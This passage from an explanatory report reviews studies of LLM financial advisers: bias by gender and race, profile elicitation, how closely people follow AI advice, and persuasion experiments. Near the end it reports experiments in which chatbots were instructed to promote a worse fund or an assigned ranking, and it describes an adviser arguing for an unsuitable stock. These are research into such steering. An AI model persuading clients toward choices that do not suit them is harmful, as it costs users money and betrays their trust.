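The structured prompt changed much more than the facts, so better advice can't be attributed to the fuller profile alone. The prompt included instructions for GPT-5.2 to act in the client's best interest as an adviser trained in life-cycle planning, assumptions about returns and taxes, and a direct request for dollar amounts. It also left out everything the respondents had written about their worries and plans.

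Another check in the study comes closer to isolating the effect of the facts. It kept the respondents' own prompts, added the same facts about the person, and asked for dollar amounts. The table compares the three versions. The percentages for the structured prompt come from the March draft by Choukhmane and colleagues.

| | Own prompts | Own prompts plus the facts | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
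| Saving rates that are multiples of 10% | 31% | 19% | 15% |
| Withdrawals of 4% of savings or less | 98% | 92% | 9% |
| Fall in spending after job loss | About 50% | Nearly the same | Smaller and shorter |
| Rebalancing | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |

Adding the facts made the saving rates less rounded and otherwise changed little. The big change in withdrawals must come mostly from the rest of the structured prompt. An obvious possible cause is the line "I do not care about wealth after death," but nobody has tested it separately. Respondents were unlikely to include that in their own prompts, though an interviewer could ask whether the client wants to leave money to anyone. Neither version added the client's debts, deadlines or risk tolerance, so the study provides little evidence about the value of the kind of profile an interview produces.

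### Who gets which advice

The researchers then ran the simulation again using only women's prompts, then only men's, and repeated this with prompts grouped by users' financial literacy and experience with AI. The simulated people and their luck stayed the same each time, so any difference between groups came from the prompts and GPT-5.2's answers.

| Prompts written by | Savings at 60 | Average stock share | Total saved from pay |
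|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | $60,000 lower (4.1%) | 2.9 points lower | Nearly the same |
| People who got any of five financial literacy questions wrong, compared with those who got all five right | $46,000 lower (4.1%) | 1.6 points lower | Slightly higher |
| People who had not used AI for financial advice, compared with those who had | $100,000 lower (5.7%) | 0.4 points lower | 4.3% lower |

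In the March draft, the standard errors of the dollar gaps are about $31,000 for gender and $26,000 for literacy, so neither gap is statistically distinguishable from zero at the usual 95% level, although the percentage gaps are. The gap for AI experience is clearer, but people who already use AI for money questions may differ from the rest in other ways, so it doesn't show that practice with AI would make anyone $100,000 richer.

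Men's prompts were more likely to mention stocks and investment strategies, and women's to mention debt, certificates of deposit and credit unions. GPT-5.2 might have been responding to these differences, or to the writer's gender, or to both. To find out, Choukhmane and colleagues took the 83% of prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. Because the label had nothing to do with who wrote the prompt, they could estimate the two effects separately:

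change in stock share = baseline − 0.96 × (a woman wrote it) − 0.54 × (the label says "woman")

Each term in brackets is 1 if true and 0 if not, and the results are in percentage points. The baseline is the average for men's prompts labeled "man" among people of similar age, income and employment. Compared with this baseline, the model recommends putting 0.96 points less in diversified stock funds when a woman's prompt is labeled "man", 0.54 points less when a man's prompt is labeled "woman", and 1.50 points less when a woman's prompt is labeled "woman". About two-thirds of the total gap comes from differences in what men and women write, and one-third comes from the model's response to the label. Each effect has a standard error of 0.15, so the label's share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to a half.

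This split applies to one year's advice and shouldn't be used to divide the $60,000. It also measures the response to a blunt statement of gender, which may differ from the response to a name or a mention of a husband.

The same method found smaller differences by race. Prompts by Black respondents led to slightly more in stock funds than those by White respondents (0.69 points with matching labels), and prompts by Asian respondents led to slightly less (0.81 points). Nearly all of these differences came from the content of the prompts. Developers may have trained their models to ignore statements such as "I am Black", so the models might still respond to names or dialect.

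### The same client with a different race or gender

Other researchers write the client's profile themselves and change only the race or gender, so their studies don't capture differences in what people ask. Choukhmane and colleagues cite one such study, by Foltyn and Olsson, in which 33 models recommended that women hold an average of 1.8 percentage points less in stocks than men.

Cude, Nicolini and Chatterjee (2026) tested the free versions of seven chatbots in August 2025 and published the results in the *Journal of Financial Planning*. They asked for advice on emergency savings, retirement withdrawals and an investment portfolio for households led by a White man, a White woman or an African American man. Quartz (2026) reports that the recommended emergency fund ranged from $19,500 to $37,500 across the chatbots. According to Peat's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (2026),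 Claude recommended the top figure for everyone, while ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended more for women and African Americans than for White men. Peat writes that all seven chatbots recommended withdrawing 4% a year in retirement for every client, but Quartz reports that two suggested 5% for some clients.

The largest difference was in DeepSeek's portfolios. The client was a 30-year-old with $300,000 to invest, a low risk tolerance, and a spouse and two children to support. DeepSeek put 75% into bonds for the African American man and 30% for the other two, a difference of $135,000. Meta AI, by contrast, gave the African American man the highest stock share of the three. Neither account mentions repeated runs, so some of the smaller differences may be chance. When Choukhmane and colleagues sent GPT-5.2 the same prompt five times, the recommended stock share typically had a standard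 deviation of 6.5 points. Variation of that size is unlikely to explain a 45-point gap, though DeepSeek's recommendations may vary more.

For a client with a low risk tolerance, 75% in bonds is arguably the better advice. DeepSeek may have given the White clients the worse advice, so the group that gets more stocks isn't always better off.

*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* uses far more data, with 5,000 recommendations from each of three newer models, and found smaller effects. GPT 5.5's recommendations did not detectably vary with gender or ethnicity. The odds that Claude Opus 4.7 would recommend a riskier portfolio were 1.44 times as high for a woman as for an otherwise identical man, the opposite of the pattern in GPT-5.2's labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly more cautious with clients who were not White. For one client near the border between two portfolios, it had a 37% chance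 of recommending the riskiest portfolio if he was White, 29% if he was Black, 28% if he was Asian and 27% if he was Hispanic. The portfolios' stock shares differ by 30 percentage points, so his expected stock share was two or three points lower if he was not White. The evidence for Gemini is borderline (p = 0.035), and the results don't establish that it differs from the other two models on ethnicity.

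The profiles in that study always stated risk tolerance, which may have made the models less likely to infer it from gender. But the test could have missed an effect as small as GPT-5.2's half-point difference, so its null results don't contradict the label experiment.

The choice of model affected the advice more than the client's gender or ethnicity did. For the same White client, the chance of the riskiest portfolio was 4% with GPT 5.5, 17% with Claude and 37% with Gemini. Claude recommended more risk for education savings than for retirement, while the other two recommended much less. All three models agreed on only 73% of clients.

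### Tailoring or stereotyping

Two people can legitimately get different advice if they differ in a way that changes what they need or want. A woman who writes that she owes money on a credit card should usually put less into stocks than a man with no debts, and presumably some of the gap that comes from what users write reflects differences like this. But someone who asks only about certificates of deposit may prefer them or may not know about stock funds, and a chatbot that answers at once can't tell which. An adviser that interviews the user first can explain the alternatives and ask which they prefer, so personalization might reduce this part of the gap.

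The part that comes from the label is much harder to defend. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 may treat gender as a clue to risk tolerance or job security, or may repeat stereotypes from its training data. Even if women are more cautious on average, the average is a poor guide to one woman's attitude, and the adviser can ask her. She also can't correct the adviser's assumption if she doesn't know about it.

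A reasonable test is to replace a trait in the profile with the fact it is supposed to stand for. If gender stands for risk tolerance, it should stop affecting the advice once the client has stated her risk tolerance. Chatterjee suggested to Peat that a chatbot might recommend a larger emergency fund to a minority man because it assumes he would take longer to find work. A long job search is a good reason for a larger fund, but the chatbot should use his occupation and work history, not his race, to estimate how long the search would take.

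Some personal traits belong in the profile. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* treats age, marital status and type of employment as sometimes relevant, and all three of its models recommended less risk to older clients and to those with dependents. Age affects how many years of pay a client has left, although Bakshi and colleagues found that advice to clients under 40 also changes the most when they answer the risk question differently. Gender is arguably useful only because women live longer on average and need their savings to last longer, which hardly supports giving them less in stocks.

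A builder can leave gender and race out of the stored profile, but a transcript that mentions "my husband" or a client's name may still reveal them, so the adviser needs testing with these details changed. If GPT-5.2's answers vary as much as usual, five repeats of each version would probably be enough to notice a gap of 12 points or more in the stock share. Reliably detecting the half-point effect of the gender label would take roughly 2,300 answers for each label.

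## An experiment from interview to investment choice

Simulated savers follow every recommendation, and audits examine only the model's answers. Testing whether personalized advice leads to better choices requires interviewing real people, advising them and seeing what they pick. Takehiro Takayanagi and colleagues at the universities of Tokyo and Glasgow did this in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* They measured how accurately an LLM adviser recorded people's preferences, how well those people then ranked four stocks, and how they rated the adviser.

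### Playing an investor with known preferences

Testers can't normally compare a profile with someone's true preferences, because nobody has a list of them. The researchers therefore supplied the preferences. Each participant read a story of 150 to 200 words about one of three fictional investors, then played that investor.

One story is about Jason Matthews, a 30-year-old who works in IT at an insurance company. He likes steady returns and buys well-established companies that can survive a downturn and pay regular dividends, which are cash payments to shareholders. The story implies three preferences:

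- Value stocks, which are cheap compared with the company's profits or assets. The alternative is growth stocks, which cost more because investors expect profits to rise quickly.
- Regular dividends.
- Defensive stocks, also called non-cyclical, from companies such as food makers whose sales hold up in a recession. The alternative is cyclical stocks, such as carmakers.

Participants saw only the story, and the researchers kept the list as an answer key. The second investor likes high-growth healthcare companies and takes measured risks. The third buys undervalued companies with long-term potential, accepts short-term swings and invests in cyclical industries.

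The adviser ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. It interviewed each participant until it judged that it had covered its list of preferences, then summarized the answers into a profile. The participant then discussed four stocks with the adviser, each in a separate conversation, and ranked them by how likely they were to buy each one. The adviser was meant to explain how each stock fitted the participant, without promoting any. Its prompt contained a summary of the company's business, monthly share prices for 2023 and material from the latest earnings call, in which managers discuss results with analysts. The researchers set the conversations on December 30, 2023, so that the model could not draw on what happened to the stocks afterwards.

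A financial expert had given each stock one point for each of the investor's three preferences it met. For Jason, Coca-Cola scored 3, Walmart 2, JPMorgan Chase 1 and Amazon 0. The experiment measured decision quality by how closely a participant's ranking matched the expert ranking, which ordered the stocks by score.

Each participant took part in one of two comparisons and used two advisers. In the first comparison, only one adviser received the profile. In the second, both received it, but the researchers instructed one to be extroverted and the other to be conscientious.

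The paper reports 64 participants and the conference poster reports 60, all students from the UK and Japan. The ratings seem to come from fewer people. Each rating is a whole number, so an average can show how many people gave ratings. For example, an average of 4.138 could come from 29 people whose ratings total 120, but not from 30 people, because no whole number divided by 30 rounds to 4.138. The published averages fit 29 people in the profile comparison and 26 in the persona comparison.

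### How accurate the profiles were

The researchers checked each profile against the answer key by hand and calculated

elicitation accuracy = preferences recorded correctly / preferences in the answer key

If Jason's profile says "value", "regular dividends" and "cyclical", its accuracy is 2/3, or 0.67. A human expert carried out the same kind of interview for comparison.

| Investor in the story | LLM adviser | Human expert |
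|---|---|---|
| Growth-oriented, healthcare | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Conservative, wants income | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Risk-taking, value stocks | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The LLM matched the expert on the first investor and came close on the second. It correctly recorded barely half of the risk taker's preferences, about what it would get by guessing on questions with two possible answers.

The expert's scores come from only nine interviews, or 27 preferences, and are consistent with 23 correct answers. If we treat those 27 answers as independent, the expert's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 0.66 to 0.96. The LLM's average of 0.70 is within that range, so the difference between the two averages could be due to chance. The LLM's drop from about 0.8 to 0.53 is more informative because it doesn't depend on those nine interviews.

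The team's conference slides give examples of mistakes, some of them made by the participants. One participant said they preferred non-cyclical stocks, then expressed interest in "consumer discretionary" companies, which are cyclical because people buy less from them in a recession. Another liked companies with high growth potential but chose value stocks when the adviser asked about investment style.

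The model also made mistakes. One participant said they were young, wanted aggressive growth and were happy to take risks. But they had earlier mentioned "stable companies" or long-term investing, and the model inferred that they were cautious and steered them towards dividend-paying value stocks such as large utilities. When a participant wavered between growth and value, the model could settle on growth without asking which they preferred.

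The third investor was probably the hardest to record because the preferences don't fit the popular picture of a risk taker, whom many people would expect to buy growth stocks. The phrase "long-term potential" in the description reinforces that expectation. The other two stories are easier, since a cautious person who likes dividends and defensive companies is a familiar type. A model that fills gaps from stereotypes, or a participant who skimmed the story, would do well on those two investors and badly on the third, as this model did.

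Elicitation accuracy can't separate these causes. If a participant misreads the story and says "growth", a profile that records "growth" matches the interview but is still marked wrong. To know whether to fix the model's summary or its questions, a builder would need to compare the profile with both the transcript and the answer key. To avoid the jargon, the adviser could ask whether the user would rather buy an unpopular company cheaply or pay more for one whose profits may rise fast, and describe a cyclical company as one whose profits halve in a recession and recover later.

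### Scoring a ranking of four stocks

To compare a participant's ranking with the expert's, the researchers used Spearman's correlation, written ρ. For each stock, let d be the difference between its position in the two rankings. With n stocks and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where Σd² means the sum of the squared differences. For four stocks, n × (n² − 1) is 4 × 15, or 60, and the formula becomes

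ρ = 1 − Σd² / 10

Misplacing one stock can make the correlation negative. Suppose a participant playing Jason ranks Amazon first and leaves the other three stocks in the expert's order. Amazon has moved up three places and each of the others down one, so Σd² is 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12 and ρ is −0.2.

| Participant's order for Jason, first to last | Σd² | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Coca-Cola, Walmart, JPMorgan, Amazon (the expert's order) | 0 | 1 |
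| Walmart, Coca-Cola, JPMorgan, Amazon | 2 | 0.8 |
| Walmart, Coca-Cola, Amazon, JPMorgan | 4 | 0.6 |
| JPMorgan, Walmart, Coca-Cola, Amazon | 8 | 0.2 |
| Amazon, Coca-Cola, Walmart, JPMorgan | 12 | −0.2 |
| Amazon, JPMorgan, Walmart, Coca-Cola | 20 | −1 |

With only four stocks, luck has a large effect on each participant's score. Four of the 24 possible orders score 0.8 or more, so a participant who ranked the stocks at random would have a one-in-six chance of looking almost as good as the expert. Only the average over many participants is worth interpreting.

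### Rankings with and without a profile

| Adviser | Average ρ |
|---|---|
| Without the profile | 0.11 |
| With the profile, everyone | 0.31 |
| With the profile, after a successful interview | 0.48 |
| With the profile, after a failed interview | −0.23 |

The profile produced a gain of 0.20, the same as if each participant had put one more pair of neighbouring stocks in the right order. At 0.31, participants' rankings were still far from the expert's.

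The published table marks results that differ significantly from the adviser without a profile, and the 0.31 is not marked. A rough calculation puts the 95% range for the gain at about −0.10 to 0.50, which includes zero. This assumes that 29 people used both advisers and that real scores vary about as much as scores from ranking four stocks at random, which have a standard deviation of 0.58. The range would be narrower if people who ranked well with one adviser tended to rank well with the other. The profile probably helped, but the study can't rule out that it made no difference.

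The researchers counted an interview as successful if its accuracy was at least 0.5, meaning that it got at least two of the three preferences right. A successful interview could therefore still get one preference wrong, which may partly explain why even the successful group averaged only 0.48.

The averages also reveal roughly how many interviews failed. If f is the share that failed, the two groups must combine to give the overall figure:

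0.481 × (1 − f) − 0.228 × f = 0.310

This gives f = 0.24, or seven or eight people out of about 30. With seven people, the 95% range around −0.23 runs from about −0.66 to 0.20. That range includes both zero, the average for random ranking, and 0.11, which participants scored without a profile. Seven or eight people are therefore too few to establish the slides' conclusion that poor elicitation leads to advice "worse than no personalization". The gap of 0.71 between successful and failed interviews is hard to explain by chance alone.

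### Whether the bad profile caused the bad ranking

A wrong profile could lead someone to a bad ranking. Suppose Jason's profile recorded the opposite of all three of his preferences: growth stocks, no dividends and cyclical industries. Amazon, which meets none of his real preferences, would then meet every recorded one, and Coca-Cola would meet none. An adviser that followed this profile would lead him to the reverse of the expert's order. If the profile had only one or two errors, the order would be partly wrong.

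But the researchers did not randomly assign which interviews failed, so a participant's own confusion could have produced both the bad profile and the bad ranking. Someone who confuses growth with value will give misleading answers in the interview and will also struggle to see that Coca-Cola suits Jason better than Amazon. That person would rank the stocks badly even if the adviser never saw a profile.

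Suppose, as an invented example, that 22 of 29 participants understood the story and 7 did not. Without a profile, the first group might average 0.25 and the second −0.33, which gives the reported overall average of 0.11. With a profile, the two groups average 0.48 and −0.23, as reported. In this example, the profile helps both groups, by 0.23 and 0.10. The reported averages are consistent with both this example and the researchers' interpretation. Comparing 0.48 with 0.11 is also misleading, because only the second average includes the confused participants.

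The stories may add to the problem. The LLM recorded the risk-taking investor least accurately, so people playing that investor probably make up much of the failed group. Each investor also had a different set of four stocks. If the risk-taking investor's stocks were harder to rank than Jason's, the failed group would score lower even if its members understood everything.

A tester could isolate the effect of the profile by skipping the interview and randomly giving each participant's adviser either a correct profile or a deliberately wrong one.

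Even with an accurate profile, an adviser can use what it knows about a client to argue for an unsuitable choice. In the paper's illustration of a typical conversation, the user prefers stocks that withstand economic swings and doubts whether Amazon is one of them. The adviser replies that Amazon's cloud business adds growth and is less affected by such swings. This is relevant to the user's preference, but it supports a stock that the expert thought met none of the preferences of Jason, who also wants defensive companies. A test should check whether the adviser also gives the reasons against a stock.

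### What the participants noticed

After ranking the stocks, participants rated each adviser on seven statements, using a scale from 1 to 7.

| Rating | What the participant was judging |
|---|---|
| Perceived personalization | Whether the adviser understood their needs |
| Emotional trust | Whether they felt comfortable relying on it |
| Trust in competence | Whether it knew the stock well |
| Intention to use | Whether they would use it as an aid |
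| Perceived usefulness | Whether its suggestions were good |
| Overall satisfaction | Whether they were satisfied with it |
| Information provision | Whether it provided financial knowledge |

The ratings were nearly the same with and without the profile. According to the slides, only information provision improved significantly. This may be a false positive, because seven independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 30% chance of producing at least one. The chance here is probably somewhat lower because the tests are not independent, since someone who likes an adviser will tend to rate it highly on everything.

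Surprisingly, the rating for understanding participants' needs did not clearly improve, even though only one of the two advisers had been told about them. Perhaps the small model made little use of the profile. Participants could also mention their preferences while discussing a stock, so the adviser without a profile could respond to them too.

One inference in the slides is that users couldn't tell when personalization had improved their decisions. That may be true, but the improvement is uncertain, and a comparison of 29 people could easily miss a half-point difference in the ratings. Participants also rated the advisers without having seen the expert's ranking, so they had to judge the advice with the same limited knowledge of stocks that made them need it, as real clients do.

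### An extroverted adviser and a conscientious one

The second comparison changed the adviser's persona, the personality its builder instructs it to adopt. Extroversion and conscientiousness are two of the "Big Five" traits psychologists use to describe personality. An extroverted person is outgoing and talkative, and a conscientious one is careful and organized.

| Persona, both with the profile | Average ρ |
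|---|---|
| Extroverted | 0.12 |
| Conscientious | 0.26 |

Participants were more willing to use the extroverted adviser, although they ranked stocks worse after talking to it. According to the slides, they also had more emotional trust in it. On the poster, it scores 11.88% higher than the conscientious adviser for intention to use and 5.88% higher for overall satisfaction, percentages that apparently come from dividing one average rating by the other. If the conscientious adviser averaged 4 for intention to use, an 11.88% increase would put the extroverted one at about 4.5. That half-point difference is easier to interpret than the percentage, which depends on where the scale starts. If the same ratings were shifted down by one point, to a scale from 0 to 6, the increase would be about 16%.

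The paper's abstract describes this as a possible inverse relationship between the quality of advice and how users feel about it. That would require the extroverted adviser to have given worse advice, and the evidence for this is weak. The difference in rankings, 0.14, is not marked as significant, and the same rough calculation as before, with 26 people, gives a 95% range of about −0.18 to 0.45. The rankings also measure participants' decisions rather than the advice itself, and a participant can make a bad decision after good advice.

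An inverse relationship would also have to appear among individuals, and the two averages can't show whether it does. The participants who liked the extroverted adviser best may have ranked stocks well with it, while those who disliked it ranked them badly. The averages do support the narrower conclusion that a more appealing persona brought no visible improvement in decisions. A builder who chose between these two advisers only by users' intention to use them would have picked the one with the lower ranking score.

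An extroverted adviser might lead to worse rankings by being enthusiastic about every stock. If it praises Amazon as warmly as Coca-Cola, Jason has less basis for ranking one above the other. A careful adviser is more likely to dwell on how a stock doesn't fit the profile. A tester could check this by counting how often each adviser points out a mismatch.

The persona results are a reason not to expect every adviser with a profile to produce the 0.20 gain seen in the first comparison. Users of the extroverted adviser, which had the profile, scored 0.12, almost the same as the 0.11 for the adviser without a profile. Users of the conscientious adviser scored 0.26, below the 0.31 for the adviser with a profile and no persona. These are different groups of people, so the personas may not be responsible for the lower scores.

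### Students in a role, and a small model

Role play made the experiment possible because it gave every participant preferences that the researchers could check. But participants had to understand someone else's story before they could answer, whereas a real client only has to report her own wishes. This difference probably makes the interview look less accurate than it would be with clients who know what they want.

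The experiment may make the interview look better than it would be with clients who don't know what they want. Jason's preferences are settled and are all in the story. The nurse who said "I think" when asked about a 30% fall has no story to consult, and researchers would have no answer key for scoring her profile.

Participants also had none of their own money at stake, so they had less reason to question the adviser or look up a term than someone about to invest their savings.

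The decision was narrow. The answer keys cover tastes in stocks, such as industry, style, dividends and sensitivity to the economy, but leave out debts, emergency savings and the date the money is needed, which affect most people's investments far more. Participants ranked four individual companies and could not choose a diversified fund. They could match the expert's ranking perfectly even though the nurse with a car to buy should probably own none of the four. A high score therefore means only that the user picked the stocks that fit some stated tastes, which is a small part of suitability.

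Llama 3.1 8B was small even for its time, and models in late 2026 are far more capable. A current model would probably invent fewer preferences and explain terms better. It might also rely more on the profile, which could help or harm depending on whether the profile is right. A better model still won't remove participants' confusion unless it notices the confusion and asks about it. The 0.70 and 0.31 figures are therefore poor predictions of how a new product would perform.

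### The search for a replication

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a current model. The same team had tested a closely related system in a pilot with 20 people. *FinPersona* (Takayanagi, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports that personalization led to more accurate decisions but not necessarily to more satisfaction. This agrees with the larger study but adds little independent support, because it comes from the same researchers and much the same design.

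The closest later experiment is *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), in which 240 US investors ranked three drug companies, discussed them with GPT-5.4 and ranked them again. The companies were real but anonymous, and the researchers chose them so that no ranking was correct. GPT-5.4 argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, whatever the participant preferred. In half of the conversations, it tied its arguments to the participant's job, age, income, household and values. Separately, in half of the conversations, it matched its style to the participant's personality.

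When the arguments were personal, 59% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35% otherwise, and their rankings moved closer to the AI's. Matching the style had no reliable effect on rankings. Participants noticed that the arguments were about them, but neither kind of personalization detectably changed how they rated the AI's quality or trustworthiness.

This experiment can't show whether personalization improves decisions, because the task had no right answer. But GPT-5.4 argued for a ranking that was assigned without regard to what suited the participant, and personal arguments still made that ranking more persuasive. If the same happens with an adviser that has a wrong profile of the user, the user may well follow it towards the wrong stocks, as Takayanagi and his colleagues suggest. The comparison with their study is loose, because GPT-5.4 argued for a particular ranking,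 while their Llama adviser was only supposed to inform.

Other recent work uses newer models but doesn't measure people's choices. *Fund2Persona* (2026) builds adviser personas from the documents that investment funds publish, and tests them with simulated investors and with other models as judges. In a pilot check, 15 people with finance or investing experience compared pairs of personalized answers, and their preferences matched the model judges' 79% of the time (chance would be 50%). The check measured only which answer experienced readers preferred, and a beginner might still make a worse decision after reading that answer. The test by Wang and colleagues scores models' rankings, not the decisions people make with the models' help.

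It is also unclear whether the interview itself helps. In April 2026, *One Size Fits None* left to future work whether an adviser that gathers information over several turns produces better outcomes than one that answers at once. The Tokyo and Glasgow experiment didn't compare the interview with a simple form, so it doesn't settle this either. A form could have asked Jason's three questions in under a minute, with a definition beside each term, and might have recorded his preferences just as well.

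## Measuring how far people follow the advice

The accuracy of a client's profile matters only if she follows the advice based on it. If the adviser recommends a savings account for the nurse's car money and she buys a stock fund with it anyway, the interview made no difference. To estimate what a profile is worth, a tester needs to know how much of the advice clients follow when they invest.

Checking whether people's portfolios match the advice isn't enough. Someone who always meant to hold 60% in stocks looks obedient when the adviser recommends 60%. A better test gives similar people different advice and compares what they do. Pass-through is the share of the difference in advice that shows up in their final choices:

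pass-through = difference in average final choices / difference in advice

Suppose a tester recommends 70% in stocks to a random half of a group and 30% to the other half. If the first half ends up with 55% in stocks on average and the second with 41%, the 14-point gap is 35% of the 40-point gap in advice. This percentage measures how much the advice influenced people, not whether the advice was right for them.

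### Two portfolios for 400 employees

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, measured pass-through among 400 employees in South Korea, aged 35 to 55, with workplace pensions in which the employee bears the investment risk. In spring 2024, participants divided a hypothetical pension balance among 11 products, using a table of past returns and risks. Each participant then saw an AI recommendation beside their own allocation and could revise that allocation. A small real bonus depended on how the final portfolio performed in a simulation.

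Two OpenAI models produced the recommendations from the same table. GPT-4 Turbo put 60% into high-risk products and 20% into low-risk ones, while GPT-4o put 20% into high-risk products and 40% into low-risk ones. The researchers used one fixed portfolio from each model and randomly assigned which one each participant saw.

To reduce 11 percentages to one number, they placed every portfolio on a line between the two recommendations:

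position = (A − C) · (p − C) / |A − C|²

Here A is the aggressive recommendation, C the conservative one and p the participant's portfolio, each a list of 11 percentages, one per product. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and |A − C|² is A − C multiplied by itself in this way. C scores 0, A scores 1, and an equal mixture of the two scores 0.5. Adjusted for people's starting points, the average final score was 0.37 higher among those who saw the aggressive portfolio than among those who saw the conservative one. Pass-through was therefore about 37%, with a 95% range of 30% to 43%.

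| Feature of the portfolio | Difference in advice | Difference in final choices | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in high-risk products | 40 points | 13.7 points | 34% |
| Share in low-risk products | −20 points | −7.7 points | 39% |
| Expected yearly return | 3.1 points | 1.2 points | 39% |
| Volatility | 6.3 points | 2.1 points | 34% |
| Number of products held | −3 | −0.8 | 28% |

The 37% figure covers both participants who revised their portfolio and those who didn't. About 19% left theirs unchanged. Of the 81% who revised it, 95% moved towards the recommendation, and on average revisers covered about half the distance. They were responding to the specific portfolio they saw, since their changes closely tracked its percentages and were unrelated to those in the recommendation the other group received.

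Choi and colleagues found that the choice of recommendation changed how much risk people took but had no detectable effect on the Sharpe ratio, which is a portfolio's expected return above a safe product divided by its volatility. This doesn't show whether AI advice improves portfolios, because both groups received it and there was no comparison group that revised without it. The two recommended portfolios also had similar Sharpe ratios. The conservative one has the higher ratio assuming the products' returns are unrelated, and the aggressive one does if they are moderately correlated.

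Half of each group also saw a short paragraph explaining the recommended mix. Pass-through was 41% with the explanation and 32% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% range for the difference runs from about −4 to 22 points, so explanations may still help a good deal. The explanations tested here described the products and could not mention the reader's own circumstances.

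Neither portfolio was personalized. A 36-year-old with no debts and a 55-year-old with many had the same chance of seeing the aggressive one, so the 37% measures pass-through for a generic recommendation. Pass-through could be higher for an adviser that gives a personal reason, such as "because you need the money in 18 months". In Rahman and colleagues' experiment with drug companies, personal arguments made people more likely to change their ranking. Pass-through could also be lower if the client reads the reason and notices that the profile is wrong.

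Some people resist advice because they misjudge their own choice. In the pension experiment, 27% of participants believed that their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the recommendation, but only 3% had such a portfolio. Those who were mistaken moved about 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. They changed their portfolios as much as others did, but less of the change was toward the recommendation. The researchers asked about this belief after the decision, though, so some participants may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

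How often an AI gives advice may affect whether people accept it. In an experiment on a series of personal-finance decisions, *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI that advised on every decision with one that sometimes withheld its advice and told users that it would. The advice was equally good in both versions, but selective advice raised acceptance among people who considered themselves expert and tended to lower it among those who didn't. An AI adviser with information about how experienced its clients feel could therefore advise confident clients less often and novices on every decision. Involving a human may also matter. In a field experiment with a large European savings bank, *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) found that customers followed advice more closely when it came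 from a human adviser working with an AI than when it came from the AI alone.

### Steering people to the better or worse fund

The pension task had no right answer, so it can't tell us whether following the advice helped. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, built a task that does have one. Participants decided how much of a 100-unit income to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index. Fund A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, and Fund B took 6 units and 3%. For a payment of x units, the share that survives the fees is

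what is left = (x − charge per payment) × (1 − final fee)

Someone who pays in 100 units keeps 98 × 0.91, or 89.2, with Fund A and 94 × 0.97, or 91.2, with Fund B. Someone who pays in 30 units keeps more with Fund A, 25.5 compared with 23.3. The break-even point is about 67 units. The index's return multiplies both results equally, so at any other amount one fund is a dominated option, worse for every investor who pays in that amount.

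The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini and was given the amount the participant had invested and a randomly chosen fund to promote. One version had a neutral description, while another belonged to the participant's bank, which participants knew could profit from their choice. Other participants chatted with a human, who earned £2.50 if the participant picked the fund the human had to promote.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
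|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90% | 35% |
| Human without financial training | 80% | 49% |
| Human who works as a financial adviser | 82% | 38% |

Without advice, 64% chose the better fund. The neutral chatbot raised that share by almost 24 points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29 points when it promoted the worse one. By the definition above, its pass-through was about 53%.

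These figures give a rough idea of how often such an adviser has to be right to help. If the neutral chatbot promotes the better fund a share q of the time, the share of good choices is 34.4% + 52.8% × q. People made good choices 63.7% of the time on their own, so they would do better without the chatbot if q were below about 55%. GPT-5 mini identified the better fund in 99% of 1,000 trials when the researchers asked it neutrally, so the bad advice came from its instructions.

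A mistaken profile could do the same damage even if the adviser isn't designed to mislead, because it would still argue for the wrong product. In the stock-ranking study, *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, people whose interviews had failed ranked stocks badly, but their own confusion might have caused both the failed interviews and the bad rankings. Greubel and colleagues chose the direction of the advice at random, which rules out confusion as the explanation and shows that advice pointing the wrong way leads people to worse choices.

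Disclosing the bank's interest made no detectable difference. However, participants learned only that their choice could earn the bank a bonus, not how large the bonus was or which fund would trigger it. The experiment didn't test a more specific notice that a client could act on, such as "we earn more if you choose Fund B."

The bank's chatbot moved people more than untrained humans did, by 10 points when promoting the better fund and 14 when promoting the worse. The comparison with professionals is less certain because only 200 investors talked to one. The two chatbots, pooled, moved people more than professionals did by 6 points for the better fund, a borderline result, and by 4 points for the worse, which may be due to chance.

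Bad advice misled many people who would probably have chosen correctly on their own. Among people who invested 67 units or more, 88% chose correctly without advice, but only 48% did when the neutral chatbot promoted the worse fund. Many of those who chose correctly without advice may have been right by luck. Most people picked Fund B, which has the lower percentage fee, whether or not it was better for them. It was chosen by 88% of those for whom it was right and 72% of those for whom it was wrong. People who simply pick the lower percentage fee are easy to argue out of their choice, even when it is correct.

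### Correcting what clients believe

A client's stated preference can rest on a mistake. If she wants only funds run by professional stock pickers because she wrongly believes they earn more, a profile that faithfully records her preference leads to advice based on that mistake. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) ran three preregistered experiments, with plans filed before any data were collected, to test whether a chatbot could change such beliefs.

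Participants rated their agreement with ten common misconceptions, such as "all S&P 500 index funds are interchangeable", from −100 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). They explained why they found the one they rated highest convincing, discussed it with GPT-4o and rated it again. The model's instructions contained counterarguments from finance professors.

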